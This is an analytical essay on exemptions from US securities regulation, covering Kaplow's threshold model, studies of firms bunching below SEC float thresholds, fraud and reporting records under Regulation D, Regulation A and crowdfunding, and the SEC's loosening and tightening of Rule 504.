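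The firm with a natural size of 10 would do harm of 20 if it grew to that size and complied, but it does harm of 24 if it stays at 8 without complying. This result depends on how well the rule works. If regulation reduced harm per unit only from 3 to 2.7, the complying firm would do harm of 27, and the public would be better off with the smaller, unregulated firm. In this example the firm gives up 20% of its size, so staying small increases total harm if the rule would cut harm per unit by more than 20%, and reduces it if the rule would cut harm per unit by less.

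Kaplow combines these effects into a condition for the best threshold. In simplified notation, let T be the line, H the harm per unit from exempt output, h the harm per unit from regulated output, q the size of a complying firm that is just indifferent between complying and dropping to the line, and N the number of firms that drop as the line rises by one unit. Then:

Gain from raising the line = N × (hq − HT) + the sum, over all firms held at the line, of (profit on one more unit − H)

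With the line at 8, the indifferent firm has a size of about 10.2. When it shrinks to the line, its harm rises from 20.5 to 24, so the first term is negative. The second term depends on the natural sizes of the firms at the line. A firm with a natural size of 10 would earn 4 from one more unit and do harm of 3, so letting it grow is worthwhile. A firm with a natural size of 9 would earn only 2 from that unit, which is less than the harm, so letting it grow is a mistake.

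Compliance costs are the usual reason for exemptions, but they do not appear in the condition. When the indifferent firm drops below the threshold, it saves 5 in compliance costs and loses 5 in profit, so only the harm changes. Compliance costs still matter indirectly because they determine which firm is indifferent, but Kaplow shows that higher costs do not necessarily justify a higher threshold. If exempt output is harmful enough, the best policy is no exemption, however much compliance costs.

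A rule can also improve matters even if no firm complies with it. If the biggest firm would produce 15 without the rule and the exemption threshold is 14, the firm cuts its output to stay exempt. This reduces its profit by 1 and the harm it does by 3.

The model shows that the usual argument from compliance costs is incomplete, and that a regulator needs to know how much harm exempt and regulated firms do per unit of business. It makes no empirical estimates, and few regulators have those figures. Kaplow cites evidence from other fields that small firms can do harm out of proportion to their size. In one study, production shifted to small new plants that US inspectors rarely visited, which contributed to worse air quality.

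Kaplow also considers a tax on harm. If the government could charge every firm for the full harm it did, firms would choose the right size by themselves, and regulation could be voluntary. Liability for damage, which most financial exemptions retain, could in principle do the same job. But Kaplow notes that small firms often cannot pay a judgment and have less reputation to lose, so lawsuits deter them least, and these are the firms most likely to be exempt.

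### Companies just under the SEC's lines

The best tests of bunching come from US securities law. The SEC sorts public companies by an annual measure of their public float, the market value of the shares held by people outside the company's control group. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to check management's assessment of internal controls. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have had to comply since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

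Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether companies stayed small to keep this relief. They used difference-in-differences on 6,946 company-years from companies with a market value of $150 million or less. The comparison group was companies that had already crossed the $75 million float threshold. At the time, these companies could regain the relief only if both their revenue and their float stayed below $25 million for two years, so they had little reason to manage their float around $75 million. The study compared the two groups in 2003–2005 and in 1999–2001, before the act, sorting companies in the earlier period as if the threshold already existed.

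After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to keep their float under $75 million the following year. In the whole sample, 77% did so. Exempt companies near the threshold, with a float of at least $45 million, also made changes that lower the float. They cut investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%.

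Some companies seem to have gone further and talked down their own share price. Because the SEC measured the float at the end of the second fiscal quarter, Gao and colleagues looked at what companies announced in that quarter. The share of bad news in exempt companies' press releases rose by 29 percentage points relative to the comparison group, when the average share was 22%. The true effect is probably smaller, since the estimate comes from only 175 company-quarters. Earnings provide weaker evidence of the same behavior. Exempt companies were less likely to report higher earnings in the second quarter, and their earnings rebounded in the third.

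Companies that choose which side of a threshold to be on distort a difference-in-differences comparison. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, use that choice to estimate compliance costs. The more companies crowd below a threshold, and the further they come down to do it, the more the rule must cost them. In the example above, a researcher who saw that firms hold back from as far up as 10.2 could infer the compliance cost, since 2.2 squared is about 5.

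In a 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues studied three thresholds: $25 million, below which companies could publish simpler reports from 1992 to 2008; the $75 million line; and a $700 million line that Congress drew in 2012 for newly public companies. They used the floats that listed US companies reported from 1994 to 2018. The number of companies drops sharply at each threshold in the years when it applied. They found no crowding just below a threshold before it came into force or after it ended, and none at arbitrary values where no rule applied. This is good evidence that the rules caused the crowding, because a general preference for staying under $75 million would have shown up in the earlier years too.

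To estimate the rules' cost from this crowding, the researchers first estimated how large the indifferent company would have been without the rule. They then used another study's figures for the cost of carrying more debt and less equity than a company would like, because replacing equity with debt was the main way companies lowered their float. The published estimates of each rule's cost are 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median public company, the estimated cost of the three rules together is 4.3% of market value, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how the researchers extend the result to companies far from any threshold.

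The two studies reach different conclusions about how avoiding the threshold affects a business. Gao and colleagues found that companies invested less, which means lost growth. The 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues found that companies changed their financing but not their operations. The later study carries more weight because it covers more years and more thresholds, though its longer average could hide investment cuts in the first years after Sarbanes-Oxley. If its finding is right, companies stay below a float threshold mostly by changing their financing, and the threshold does less economic damage than the worked example suggests.

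Banks face similar thresholds under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, which sets duties by total assets. Congress raised one of the main thresholds in 2018. Alvero, Ando and Xiao applied the same approach to banks that crowd below those thresholds. They concluded that the rules imposed substantial costs, but much smaller than banks had reported. This suggests that cost estimates supplied by regulated firms may be too high.

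Bunching measures how much companies will give up to avoid a rule, but not whether companies below the threshold do harm. Two companies might hold their floats at $74 million, one because it cannot afford the audit and the other because an auditor would discover that its managers are inflating sales. A researcher would count both as evidence that the rule is expensive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell managers who want to save shareholders' money from managers who want to protect their own perks, and that their results leave open whether the exemption benefits society.

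Most exempt companies are also far below the threshold. In the 2003–2005 data, their median float was $24.8 million, a third of the threshold. They had no need to keep their float down to stay exempt, so a bunching study provides no information about them.

### What companies and investors lost without the auditor's check

Studies of the exempt companies' accounts come closer to measuring harm. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated a loss of $719 million from companies that misreported the state of their internal controls, or about $1.85 for every dollar saved.

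Both the loss and the saving are uncertain. No auditor had checked these companies' controls, so the loss depends on an estimate of how many had weaknesses they failed to report. The $388 million saving leaves out staff time, which can be large. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees by $500,000 and its internal costs by $400,000. The real saving was therefore probably well above $388 million. The comparison is stronger evidence that the exemption had a substantial hidden cost than that this cost exceeded the benefit.

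GAO followed 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, then mostly levelled off. The companies were also growing, which raises audit fees anyway. In a separate GAO estimate that controls for revenue, nonexempt companies paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones. GAO warns that neither sample represents all public companies.

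The evidence on the quality of companies' accounts is mixed. According to SEC figures reported by GAO, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material restatement (a correction to published accounts) each year in 2014–2016, compared with 2.7% of companies just above the threshold, which had the auditor's check. These similar rates may not mean that errors were equally common, because restatements, like fraud cases, include only problems that someone found, and exempt companies have one fewer check that could find them.

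Other figures are weaker evidence against the exemptions than they seem. Exempt companies made 77% of all restatements in 2021 while accounting for 49% of filers, but 60% of those restatements came from special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy a business and were briefly popular. In GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 73% of the exempt companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, against 59% of the others. With 56 companies in one group and 44 in the other, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

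Auditors' checks of internal controls often give no warning of accounting errors. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of weak controls in advance at 34% of them and had given the other 66% a clean opinion. An exemption from Section 404(b) therefore removes a warning that has some value to investors, but that came in only about a third of these cases.

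### Emerging growth companies

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 combined a size limit with a time limit. A newly public company with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue (originally $1 billion, adjusted for inflation) counts as an "emerging growth company". It can skip the auditor's check of its internal controls, publish fewer financial statements when it goes public and adopt new accounting rules later. The status lasts at most five years and ends sooner if the company exceeds the limits on revenue or debt, or if its public float reaches $700 million and it becomes a large filer.

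The time limit should weaken the incentive to stay small. A company under the permanent $75 million threshold can save on audits every year that it keeps its float below that level. An emerging growth company in its fourth year can save for only about one more year, so it has less reason to turn down an expansion. Ewens and colleagues still found companies crowded below $700 million, which suggests that a few years of relief were worth some effort.

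Companies did benefit. According to GAO, one study found that the savings let companies spend more on research and development, and several corporate audit committee members said that small companies used the extra time to build their controls before the full rules applied. The second benefit is closer to Congress's aim of easing young companies into regulation.

Investors seem to have paid less for shares in emerging growth companies because these companies disclosed less. A 2017 study that GAO reviewed found that the companies sold their shares further below the first trading price than similar companies had before the act. Another found a wider gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold the companies' shares, a common sign that some traders know more than others. A 2021 study found that emerging growth companies paid lower fees to the banks that sold their shares but lost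 more through underpricing. Part of the saving from lighter disclosure therefore went to the first buyers.

Emerging growth companies also restated their accounts more often, at an average of 4% a year in 2014–2016, compared with 2.5% for other small exempt companies. Neither group needed the auditor's check, so its absence cannot explain the gap. Emerging growth companies are younger, and young companies make more mistakes. They also have fewer years of reporting behind them, which is as good a reason to check them as to give them time.

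Congress hoped that the status would bring more companies to the stock market, but the results are weak. GAO calls the effect on the number of public offerings unclear. In their 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues examined 21,066 venture-backed companies and estimated that removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised the yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That would have reversed only 7.4% of the decline since the 1990s.

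The SEC nevertheless proposed extending the relief in May. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would require the auditor's check only for companies whose float has reached $2 billion in two consecutive years and that have been filing reports for at least five years. Most other companies would get the lighter disclosure requirements now reserved for small or newly public ones, for as long as they stayed below the threshold.

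Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that this turns a temporary on-ramp into a permanent default. By Georgiev's count, about 1,600 companies would no longer need the auditor's check, cutting the number that do by 58%. Some of them are very large. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a float of $144 billion, would qualify because it separated from General Electric and began filing its own reports less than five years ago.

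GE Vernova already pays for the check and runs the systems being checked, so it needs little time to prepare. The five-year clock measures the age of the legal entity, and a company can restart it by splitting off a division. A time limit counted from a corporate event tends to exempt some old, large businesses along with new ones, unless the rule also caps their size during the waiting period, as the 2012 act did.

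## Misconduct and failure counted in exempt securities offerings

Bunching studies cannot cover the many exempt companies far below a threshold, so researchers have studied how those companies behave by counting court cases, closures, customer complaints and missing reports. The counts cover private sales under Regulation D, small public offerings under Regulation A, and crowdfunding.

### Fraud cases over unregistered offerings

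*Misconduct and Fraud in Unregistered Offerings*, an August 2020 study by Rachita Gullapalli of the SEC staff, is the most direct count of fraud. It covers 210 court cases over unregistered offerings, in which the defendants had solicited $7.1 billion, an average of about $34 million a case. For comparison, companies began more than 73,000 exempt offerings in 2014 and 2015.

The median fraud had run for four years before anyone filed a complaint, so a review of a new exemption after three years will miss more than half of the frauds that regulators eventually catch.

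More than a quarter of the cases involved repeat offenders, but Rule 506's bad-actor disqualification had stopped none of them. This is less surprising given that the disqualification applies only to listed events, and older ones require only disclosure. Companies check their own people, and no regulator reviews the results before the sale. The penalty is losing the exemption, which hardly deters someone who never intended to qualify for one.

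The bar has affected ordinary business more visibly. It covers the agents who sell an offering as well as the company's managers, so a bank's past violation can disqualify its client from the exemption. According to freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation* (2026), many investment banks have responded by encouraging companies to rely directly on the 1933 statute, which has no such bar. Companies that do this need not file Form D, so these sales are also missing from the data.

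Gullapalli's main finding is that most of the offerings in these cases probably never qualified for an exemption. Suppose a promoter sells unregistered notes paying 12% a year to 60 retired people recruited at free dinner seminars, few of them accredited investors. Rule 506(b) does not exempt the sale, because it bans advertising such as the seminars, allows at most 35 non-accredited buyers, and requires that those buyers get financial statements. The offering is illegal even if everything the promoter tells the buyers is true.

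This finding weakens the case for blaming Regulation D, because stricter conditions would not have stopped sellers who ignored the existing ones. But the exemption may still have helped them indirectly. Thousands of lawful offerings go unregistered every year, so a missing registration gives buyers no reason for alarm and gives regulators little help in telling unlawful offerings from lawful ones. If nearly all offerings had to be registered, a missing registration would be a warning. The 210 cases cannot show how much this helped the sellers, because there is no similar market without the exemption to compare them with.

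### Why 210 in 73,000 is not a fraud rate

Dividing the 210 cases by the 73,000 offerings gives 0.29%, or about one case for every 348 offerings. Because one figure is a count of cases and the other a count of offerings, this ratio is not the share of exempt offerings that are fraudulent.

If most of the 210 offerings never met the conditions of an exemption, they do not belong among the exempt offerings. If only a quarter met those conditions, for example, the figure would fall to 0.07%.

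Other errors make the figure too low. Court cases miss the frauds that nobody caught, so if regulators caught one in ten, the true figure would be ten times as high. Cases also come late, since a fraud that began in mid-2015 and ran for the median four years would not have reached court until mid-2019. In the other direction, the count of exempt offerings omits those that nobody reported, which makes the figure too high.

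Since nobody knows the size of these errors, the true rate could be well above or well below 0.29%. Even with the correct rate, researchers could learn little about the exemption without a comparable rate for registered offerings. To get both rates, they would have to investigate random samples of exempt and registered offerings, whether or not anyone had complained.

### A form that companies can skip

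A company that never files Form D keeps its exemption. Failing to file blocks its access to Regulation D only if a court has issued an injunction against it for that failure. A company must update the form each year while it is still selling securities in the offering, but nobody has to report that an offering has closed or how much it raised.

A startup might therefore file a notice that it is seeking $5 million and has raised $400,000, then file nothing more. A researcher could not tell whether the startup raised the rest, gave up, or went out of business.

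Even the forms that companies do file contain large errors. McCann and two colleagues at a consulting firm listed some of them in 2023 slides for the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee. One climate fund reported selling $70,000,000,001 of securities when the real figure was $70,000,001. Related funds often each report the total for the whole group, which in the five worst examples turned $64 billion of sales into $359 billion. McCann and colleagues conclude that nobody can use Form D to work out how much investors have lost, or whether fraud is more common in exempt offerings than in registered ones.

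In 2013, the SEC proposed requiring companies to file before they advertised an offering and again when they finished selling. Seven years later, the SEC had not adopted the proposal, and a House spending bill would have stopped it from loosening the private offering rules until it did, according to InvestmentNews' *House funding bill would halt SEC proposal to expand access to private markets*.

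### How many Regulation D companies close

Because Form D filings contain so little information, McCann, Qin and Yan (2024), in *Regulation D Offerings*, matched them to other records, including state business registrations. Within five years of their first Regulation D offering, 14% of the companies had fallen behind on their state filings and 30% had gone out of business.

The 30% rate for Regulation D companies is lower than the roughly 45% of new American businesses that close within five years, but the five years are counted from different points. A new business's five years begin when it opens, while a Regulation D company's begin when it first sells securities, by which time it may already have survived its riskiest period. About 65% of new businesses close within ten years, so of every 100, 55 are still open after five years and 35 after ten. About 36% of those that last five years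 therefore close within the next five. If Regulation D companies are typically a few years old when they first raise money, their record is much closer to normal than the comparison with 45% suggests.

The 30% figure also leaves out many of the companies of most interest. The study used registrations from 46 states, which, according to the slides, did not include Delaware, where venture-backed startups usually incorporate. The 46 states account for only about a fifth of the offerings sold by brokers and less than a tenth of the money in them.

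Closures were concentrated among small offerings. The slides follow 6,967 offerings that brokers sold for companies in the 46 states between 2009 and July 2022. By the end of that period, the companies behind 30% of the offerings were inactive, but those offerings had raised only 6.7% of the money. Inactive companies accounted for a much larger share of the money raised in some industries: 43% in energy, 36% in manufacturing, 34% in technology and 32% in health care. The energy figure could reflect bad faith, the 2014 collapse in oil prices, or both, and a count of closures is not enough to tell which.

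Late reports are more common among companies that use Regulation D, but the exemption may not be the cause. Some of these companies are large enough, or have enough shareholders, that they must report regularly to the SEC. By the end of 2022, 13.3% of this group had fallen behind on their reports, compared with 1% of companies that had sold securities to the public and never used Regulation D. However, public companies that turn to private investors often cannot easily sell more shares on the open market. Being in trouble could explain why they both raise money privately and file late.

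### Complaints about brokers

Brokers' customers can complain even if no regulator has noticed a problem, so complaints avoid some of the weaknesses of court cases. In McCann and colleagues' data, offerings sold by brokers account for 37% of the money. Brokers' average commissions ranged from 2.1% of the money raised for private funds to 6.6% for energy companies.

In the study, brokerage firms received more complaints per broker if they earned higher commissions on Regulation D securities and had more of their staff selling them. Complaints against brokers over losses on these securities have also risen sharply. According to the slides, 58% of the arbitration cases that customers filed in 2021 involved illiquid (hard to resell) investments.

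A broker who stands to earn a 6.6% commission could plausibly sell a risky drilling venture to someone who should not own it. The figures don't isolate exempt offerings, though, because illiquid investments also include registered products such as unlisted property funds. People also complain when they lose money, and a firm that specializes in risky securities will have more customers who lose money even if it treats them honestly. Still, Regulation D assumes that buyers can look after themselves. The study found that brokers serving ordinary retail clients sold each offering to more people, which makes that assumption harder to defend.

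### Why companies choose Rule 506

Before 1996, a company selling securities under Regulation D might have to satisfy regulators in every state where it had a buyer. Some states checked only that the company had disclosed the facts, while others could refuse an offering they considered unfair. In 1996, Congress barred states from reviewing offerings under Rule 506 but still let them prosecute fraud.

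Congress left state review in place for Rule 504, which swindlers abused in the 1990s, and for Rule 505, which allowed offerings of up to $5 million until the SEC repealed it in 2017. Most companies whose offerings were small enough for either rule used Rule 506. Rule 504 has the lightest federal conditions of the three, but a company using it to sell to buyers in eight states might have to deal with eight state regulators. Under Rule 506, the company could sell to accredited investors in all fifty states without any review. According to the slides, 97.8% of Regulation D filings from October 2013 to December 2022 used one of the two versions of Rule 506, and 1.5% used Rule 504.

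The money shows the same preference. These are the amounts that freewritings.law gives for the latest year in the SEC staff's report.

| Exemption | Raised in a year | State review before sale | Reports after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b) | $378 billion | No | None |
| Rule 506(c) | $24 billion | No | None |
| Regulation A | $1.2 billion | Tier 1 only | Regular reports under Tier 2 |
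| Rule 504 | $300 million | Usually | None |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $235 million | No | Annual report |

State regulators have argued for years that this left them unable to monitor the market. McCann and colleagues note that fraudulent Regulation D securities have been among the products that most often lead to state enforcement cases. That ranking partly reflects the size of the market, since the most widely sold products tend to produce the most cases. The *2020 Enforcement Report* from NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators, counts 738 actions against unregistered actors in 2019, up 15% from the year before. But these include financial planners and insurance agents who worked without the right license, and the figure does not isolate sales under Rule 506.

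Vermont's financial regulator made a more modest case to Congress in *Written Testimony of Michael S. Pieciak* (2019), which stressed how little anyone knows about private offerings and asked the SEC to collect better data before it loosened the rules. NASAA repeated the request in *FY 2021 Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act (H.R. 7668)* (2020), a letter supporting a provision to push the SEC toward more transparency under Rule 506.

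Nobody can now measure how ending state review affected fraud, because companies began filing Form D electronically only in 2009 and there is no usable record of the market before Congress changed the law in 1996. Measuring the effect of removing a layer of review requires collecting data before it is removed.

### The case in the exemption's favor

The record also has a favorable side, starting with the amount of money raised. McCann and colleagues cite a 2020 SEC report to Congress, which found that companies and funds raised more than $1.5 trillion under Regulation D in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion in registered offerings. From 2021 to 2023 the total was $6.2 trillion, 23% more than in registered offerings.

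Investment funds account for 87% of the money and the worst reporting errors. Other companies still reported raising about $2.6 trillion from 2009 to 2022, including $519 billion in technology and $285 billion in health care. The $7.1 billion in Gullapalli's cases is small compared with these sums. The figures do not measure how much of this money companies would have raised without the exemption, such as by registering or borrowing from a bank.

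The end of the advertising ban provides a second point in the exemption's favor. Until 2013, companies using Rule 506 could not advertise their offerings. State regulators and investor advocates feared a wave of fraud when Rule 506(c) allowed advertising for sales to verified accredited investors, but no surge is visible in the enforcement record.

This is only moderate evidence that advertising is safe. Only 6.8% of filings from 2013 to 2022 used Rule 506(c), and it raised about a sixteenth as much as Rule 506(b) in the latest year. With so few offerings, fraud could double among them without much effect on the total number of cases. Gullapalli's finding suggests another explanation. Dishonest promoters who ignored the conditions of the exemption were probably advertising before 2013 too. If so, lifting the ban would have mostly helped companies that had obeyed it and made little difference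 to dishonest ones.

### Regulation A

Regulation A lets a company sell securities to the general public after SEC staff review a shorter document than full registration requires. Since 2015 it has had two tiers. Tier 1 covers offerings of up to $20 million in a year and leaves state review in place. Tier 2 now covers up to $75 million and removes state review, but the company must provide audited accounts, file regular reports afterwards and limit how much non-accredited investors invest.

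*Analysis of the Regulation A Market* (Huang 2025), an SEC staff paper, covers June 2015 to the end of 2024. In that time, SEC staff cleared 1,426 offerings seeking $28.3 billion. Companies reported raising $9.4 billion, a third of that, although some had not finished selling or had not reported. The typical company was two years old and had one employee, about $100,000 in assets and no revenue. Only 12% were profitable.

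About four in five of the offerings used Tier 2, despite the cost of its audits and regular reports. Huang suggests that companies may have wanted the higher limit or the freedom from state review, and notes that it is unclear from the data which. The median Tier 2 offering sought $10 million, so at least half would have fit under the Tier 1 limit, and the higher limit cannot be the whole explanation. Many companies seem to have accepted an audit and years of reporting to avoid state regulators. Companies also chose to avoid state review under Regulation D, where doing so cost much less.

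There is little data on fraud under Regulation A. SEC staff reviewed the exemption in March 2020 and found "relatively few instances of legal proceedings" (Crowdfund Insider, *SEC Publishes Report on Reg A+*, 2020). The staff warned that the sample was small and that fraud can take years to surface. The warning deserves more weight than the finding because the new rules were less than five years old. If frauds under Regulation A last as long as those in Gullapalli's cases, many of those that began after the first year or so would still have been undetected.

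Investors' returns are also hard to study. Congress asked the SEC how offerings under Regulations A and D had performed, and the SEC responded with the 2020 report. But to calculate a return, a researcher needs a price at which the investor could sell. Huang found no market of any kind for the securities in 75% of the Regulation A offerings. Regulation D securities also rarely trade, and Form D contains no financial statements that a researcher could use to estimate their value.

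Huang's figures suggest that some companies stopped publishing current information. The share trading on the Expert Market, a restricted part of the over-the-counter market where ordinary investors cannot easily buy, rose from 1% at the time of the offering to 11% by the end of 2024. In late 2021, after a rule change, the market's operator moved various securities there because their issuers had no current public information. The 11% make up nearly half of all Regulation A offerings with any over-the-counter quotation. Some may have been Tier 1 companies, which have no duty to keep reporting, so the figure is not a rate of rule-breaking.

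### Crowdfunding companies that stopped reporting

Regulation Crowdfunding, in force since May 2016, is the best test of compliance because it gives companies clear duties after the sale. They must report how much they raised within five business days of closing and publish an annual report within 120 days of the end of each financial year. Researchers can check the SEC's database to see whether they did.

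*Crowdfunding's Culture of Noncompliance* (Bullard 2020) checked 362 offerings from the crowdfunding exemption's first 13 months. In almost half, the company had left out one of the four required financial statements or had not obtained the level of accountant's review it needed. Of the 196 companies that raised money, 61% filed their first annual report, 36% filed it on time, and 46% filed it either on time or one day late. Another study found that 99% of ordinary public companies' annual and quarterly reports met the same one-day standard. Of the crowdfunding companies that had to file two annual reports, only 28% filed both.

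Some of the missing companies had probably closed. SEC staff looked for bankruptcies among crowdfunding companies that had stopped filing and found none, but many small firms close without going bankrupt. Only about 80% of new American businesses survive their first year. If a fifth of the 196 companies had closed before the first report was due, and none of those had filed, about a quarter of the surviving companies would still have broken the rule.

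The penalties for not reporting appear to have been weak. A company that is behind on its annual reports may not use crowdfunding again until it catches up, but Bullard found one that had completed three successful offerings without ever filing a report. In principle, the faulty financial statements matter more. Bullard argues that a majority of the offerings may not have qualified for the exemption, in which case investors could demand their money back. This is only a legal possibility, since a court might excuse a minor failure, especially by a company that had no operations to report.

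Crowdfunding also tests whether a private gatekeeper can stand in for a regulator. Congress required companies to sell through a broker or portal partly to improve compliance. But the SEC's rules let the portal rely on the company's word that it has complied, unless the portal has reason to doubt it. One portal states that it takes no steps to verify the information on its site. A panel of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, took a stricter view in a disciplinary case against another portal and faulted it for not even looking at a company's filing. A portal earns its fee when an offering goes ahead, and checking whether a company has attached four documents takes only a few minutes, so the failures reflect weak incentives more than difficulty.

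Some companies also limited their offerings to amounts that drew less scrutiny. Those seeking more than $100,000 needed an independent accountant to review their financial statements, which cost about $3,300 on average according to one survey. In 97 of 347 first offerings, or 28%, the company set its maximum at or just below $100,000, and 36 of those 97 companies had more than $100,000 in assets. Bullard thinks most were avoiding an expense that wasn't worthwhile for a small offering, but acknowledges that some may have feared what an accountant would find.

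Later figures look worse. Martin, in *Final Disclosures Are Slipping*, reports data from Kingscrowd, which sells crowdfunding research and help with these filings, and so gains if founders worry about them. Companies had filed annual reports for 31.4% of the offerings that closed in 2022, 24.4% of those that closed in 2024 and 19.0% of those that closed in 2025. The 2025 figure is misleading because many of those companies had not yet reached their deadline when Martin published. The fall between 2022 and 2024 is better evidence of a decline, although the 2022 companies have had more time to file late. The share of offerings with reports on the amount raised fell less, from 59.9% in 2022 to 51.9% in 2025.

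These gaps also affect the SEC's statistics. According to Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Provides Analysis of Reg CF Crowdfunding Activity*, companies reported raising about $1.3 billion in 3,869 offerings by the end of 2024. The total comes from the closing reports, which about four in ten companies fail to file. If those companies raised as much on average as the rest, the real total would be about $2.2 billion.

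Missing reports make fraud in crowdfunding almost impossible to measure. The annual report is the only regular source on what a company did with its investors' money, and, as Bullard points out, a founder who has stolen the money or ruined the business is the least likely to file one. For example, 60 of 100 companies might file reports that show honest, struggling businesses while the other 40 file nothing. A researcher who studied only the filings would find no fraud, even if half of the 40 that did not file were fraudulent.

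## Rules that were loosened, tightened or due to expire

Researchers cannot tell from the 210 fraud cases over unregistered offerings how much the exemptions contributed, because there is no similar market without them. When a rule changes, they can partly solve this problem by comparing the same kind of firm before and after. The comparison fails if something else changed at the same time, such as share prices or the number of investigators. It is more convincing if the rule changed back and forth, or if similar firms stayed under the old rule throughout.

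American regulators have unintentionally run several such tests. They loosened the exemption for the smallest stock offerings and then tightened it. They required hedge funds to register, lost in court, and later imposed the requirement again. They also gave mortgage lenders relief that was set to expire.

### Rule 504 from 1992 to 1999

Before 1992, Rule 504 let a company sell up to $500,000 of securities privately, without advertising, to buyers who could not freely resell them. The company could instead sell up to $1 million publicly if it registered the offering with a state that required it to give buyers a disclosure document before the sale.

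In July 1992 the SEC dropped these conditions. A company could sell up to $1 million of shares a year to anyone and advertise the sale, and most buyers could resell their shares the same day. The change excluded only "blank check" companies, which have no specific business plan. Federal law still prohibited fraud, and states could still require registration.

SEC chairman Breeden (1992) argued in *Opening Statement of Richard C. Breeden* that the system was too expensive for small companies. A standard registered offering had cost an average of $617,000 in 1991. He also thought resale mattered, because "unless an 'exit' is available, fewer people will choose to enter an investment." He wanted the government to pursue people who defraud investors rather than restrict how honest companies raise money. Nearly all of the 66 comment letters on the wider package supported it.

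Most states required companies to register public Rule 504 offerings, but New York and the District of Columbia did not. The SEC's *Revision of Rule 504 of Regulation D, the "Seed Capital" Exemption* (1999) describes how promoters used this gap. A company "sold" its shares to nominees (people who held them on the promoters' behalf) in a place that didn't require registration. The nominees passed the shares to brokers, who telephoned strangers around the country and sold at ever higher prices. Once the brokers had sold all their shares, they stopped propping up the price, and it collapsed.

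Suppose a company sells 10 million shares to nominees at 5 cents each, raising $500,000, half of what the rule allows. The ceiling applies only to what the company raises, so if the brokers then sell the shares to the public at an average of $1, investors pay $10 million and could lose all of it.

The scheme was illegal throughout. Nominees who bought shares to distribute them counted as underwriters, so their resales needed registration, and the brokers' conduct was fraud. The 1992 change made the scheme easier by letting people sell without waiting a year and without a state official first reading a disclosure document.

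In December 1997 the SEC filed five civil actions charging 58 defendants with manipulating the market in the shares of very small companies. The SEC cited these cases when it tightened Rule 504, but did not say how many of the defendants had used Rule 504 shares. The cases came out of an undercover investigation by the FBI and federal prosecutors, so the number filed at once partly reflects how hard the authorities were looking.

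### Was the 1992 change to blame?

The best evidence that free resale led to fraud under Rule 504 comes from Rules 505 and 506, under which buyers could not freely resell their shares. In its 1998 proposal to tighten Rule 504, the SEC reported that it had not seen the same level of fraudulent trading in those shares. Companies used all three rules during the same years, so a general rise in stock fraud cannot explain the difference. But the SEC gave no counts, and companies that chose Rule 506 may have differed in other ways.

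Timing is weaker evidence because other things changed too. Between 1992 and 1998 the Dow Jones index of large American companies tripled, and the internet gave local shares a national audience. The SEC thought both had added to the opportunities for fraud. It also thought the abuse was small compared with the use of the exemption. Companies filed about 1,500 notices a year under Rule 504. The brokers' association ran a bulletin board that was a main venue for these schemes, and its officials linked only 300 to 500 applications a year for quotation there to the exemption.

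The SEC first proposed to make every Rule 504 buyer wait a year before reselling. Nearly all commenters objected that investors would pay less for shares they could not sell, even when a state had reviewed the offering. State regulators, who had the most reason to want a strict rule, also preferred something like the old rule.

The final rule, which took effect in April 1999, followed their advice. Rule 504 shares became hard to resell, and companies could no longer advertise them, with two exceptions. A company could still advertise and issue freely tradable shares if it registered in at least one state that required a public disclosure document and gave that document to buyers in states that did not require one. It could also do so under a state exemption that allowed advertising but limited sales to accredited investors.

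The final rule was narrower than the proposal because it left honest companies a way to issue tradable shares. It was stricter on advertising, however, since the proposal would have let all Rule 504 companies keep advertising. The SEC expected the cost to fall mainly on companies selling in New York and the District of Columbia, which would have to register somewhere else. Preparing and filing the usual state form cost $30,000 on average.

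Companies filed 1,505 Rule 504 notices in 1997 and 2,988 in 1998, the year the SEC announced that it planned to tighten the rule. Some companies may have hurried to sell before the change, and others may have become more careful about filing the notice, though the exemption never depended on it.

### The opening that the repair left

In 1999 the SEC said it would watch for misuse of the exception for accredited investors, and promoters did misuse it. In August 2012 the SEC charged Edward Bronson and his firm E-Lionheart with buying billions of shares at deep discounts from about 100 very small companies and reselling them to the public for roughly twice the price. They had relied on a Delaware exemption, but the deals had little or no connection to Delaware, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 22457* (2012). Many buyers did not know that the companies had just issued millions of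 new shares.

In December 2012 the SEC charged four more people, who had made about $17 million from more than a billion unregistered shares. According to the SEC's complaint, they typically claimed the same exception.

In a third case, *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Kahlon et al* (2015), a federal court in Texas ruled on the legal argument. Yossef Kahlon, a New Yorker, had a company that bought discounted shares from eleven small companies between 2008 and 2010 and quickly resold them. He claimed a Texas exemption. His company had registered to do business in Texas, but all it had done there was buy and maintain a vacant plot near downtown Dallas. The judge held that the exemption depends on where the sale takes place, not on the buyer's address, and found no evidence that Kahlon was an accredited investor or had resold only to accredited investors.

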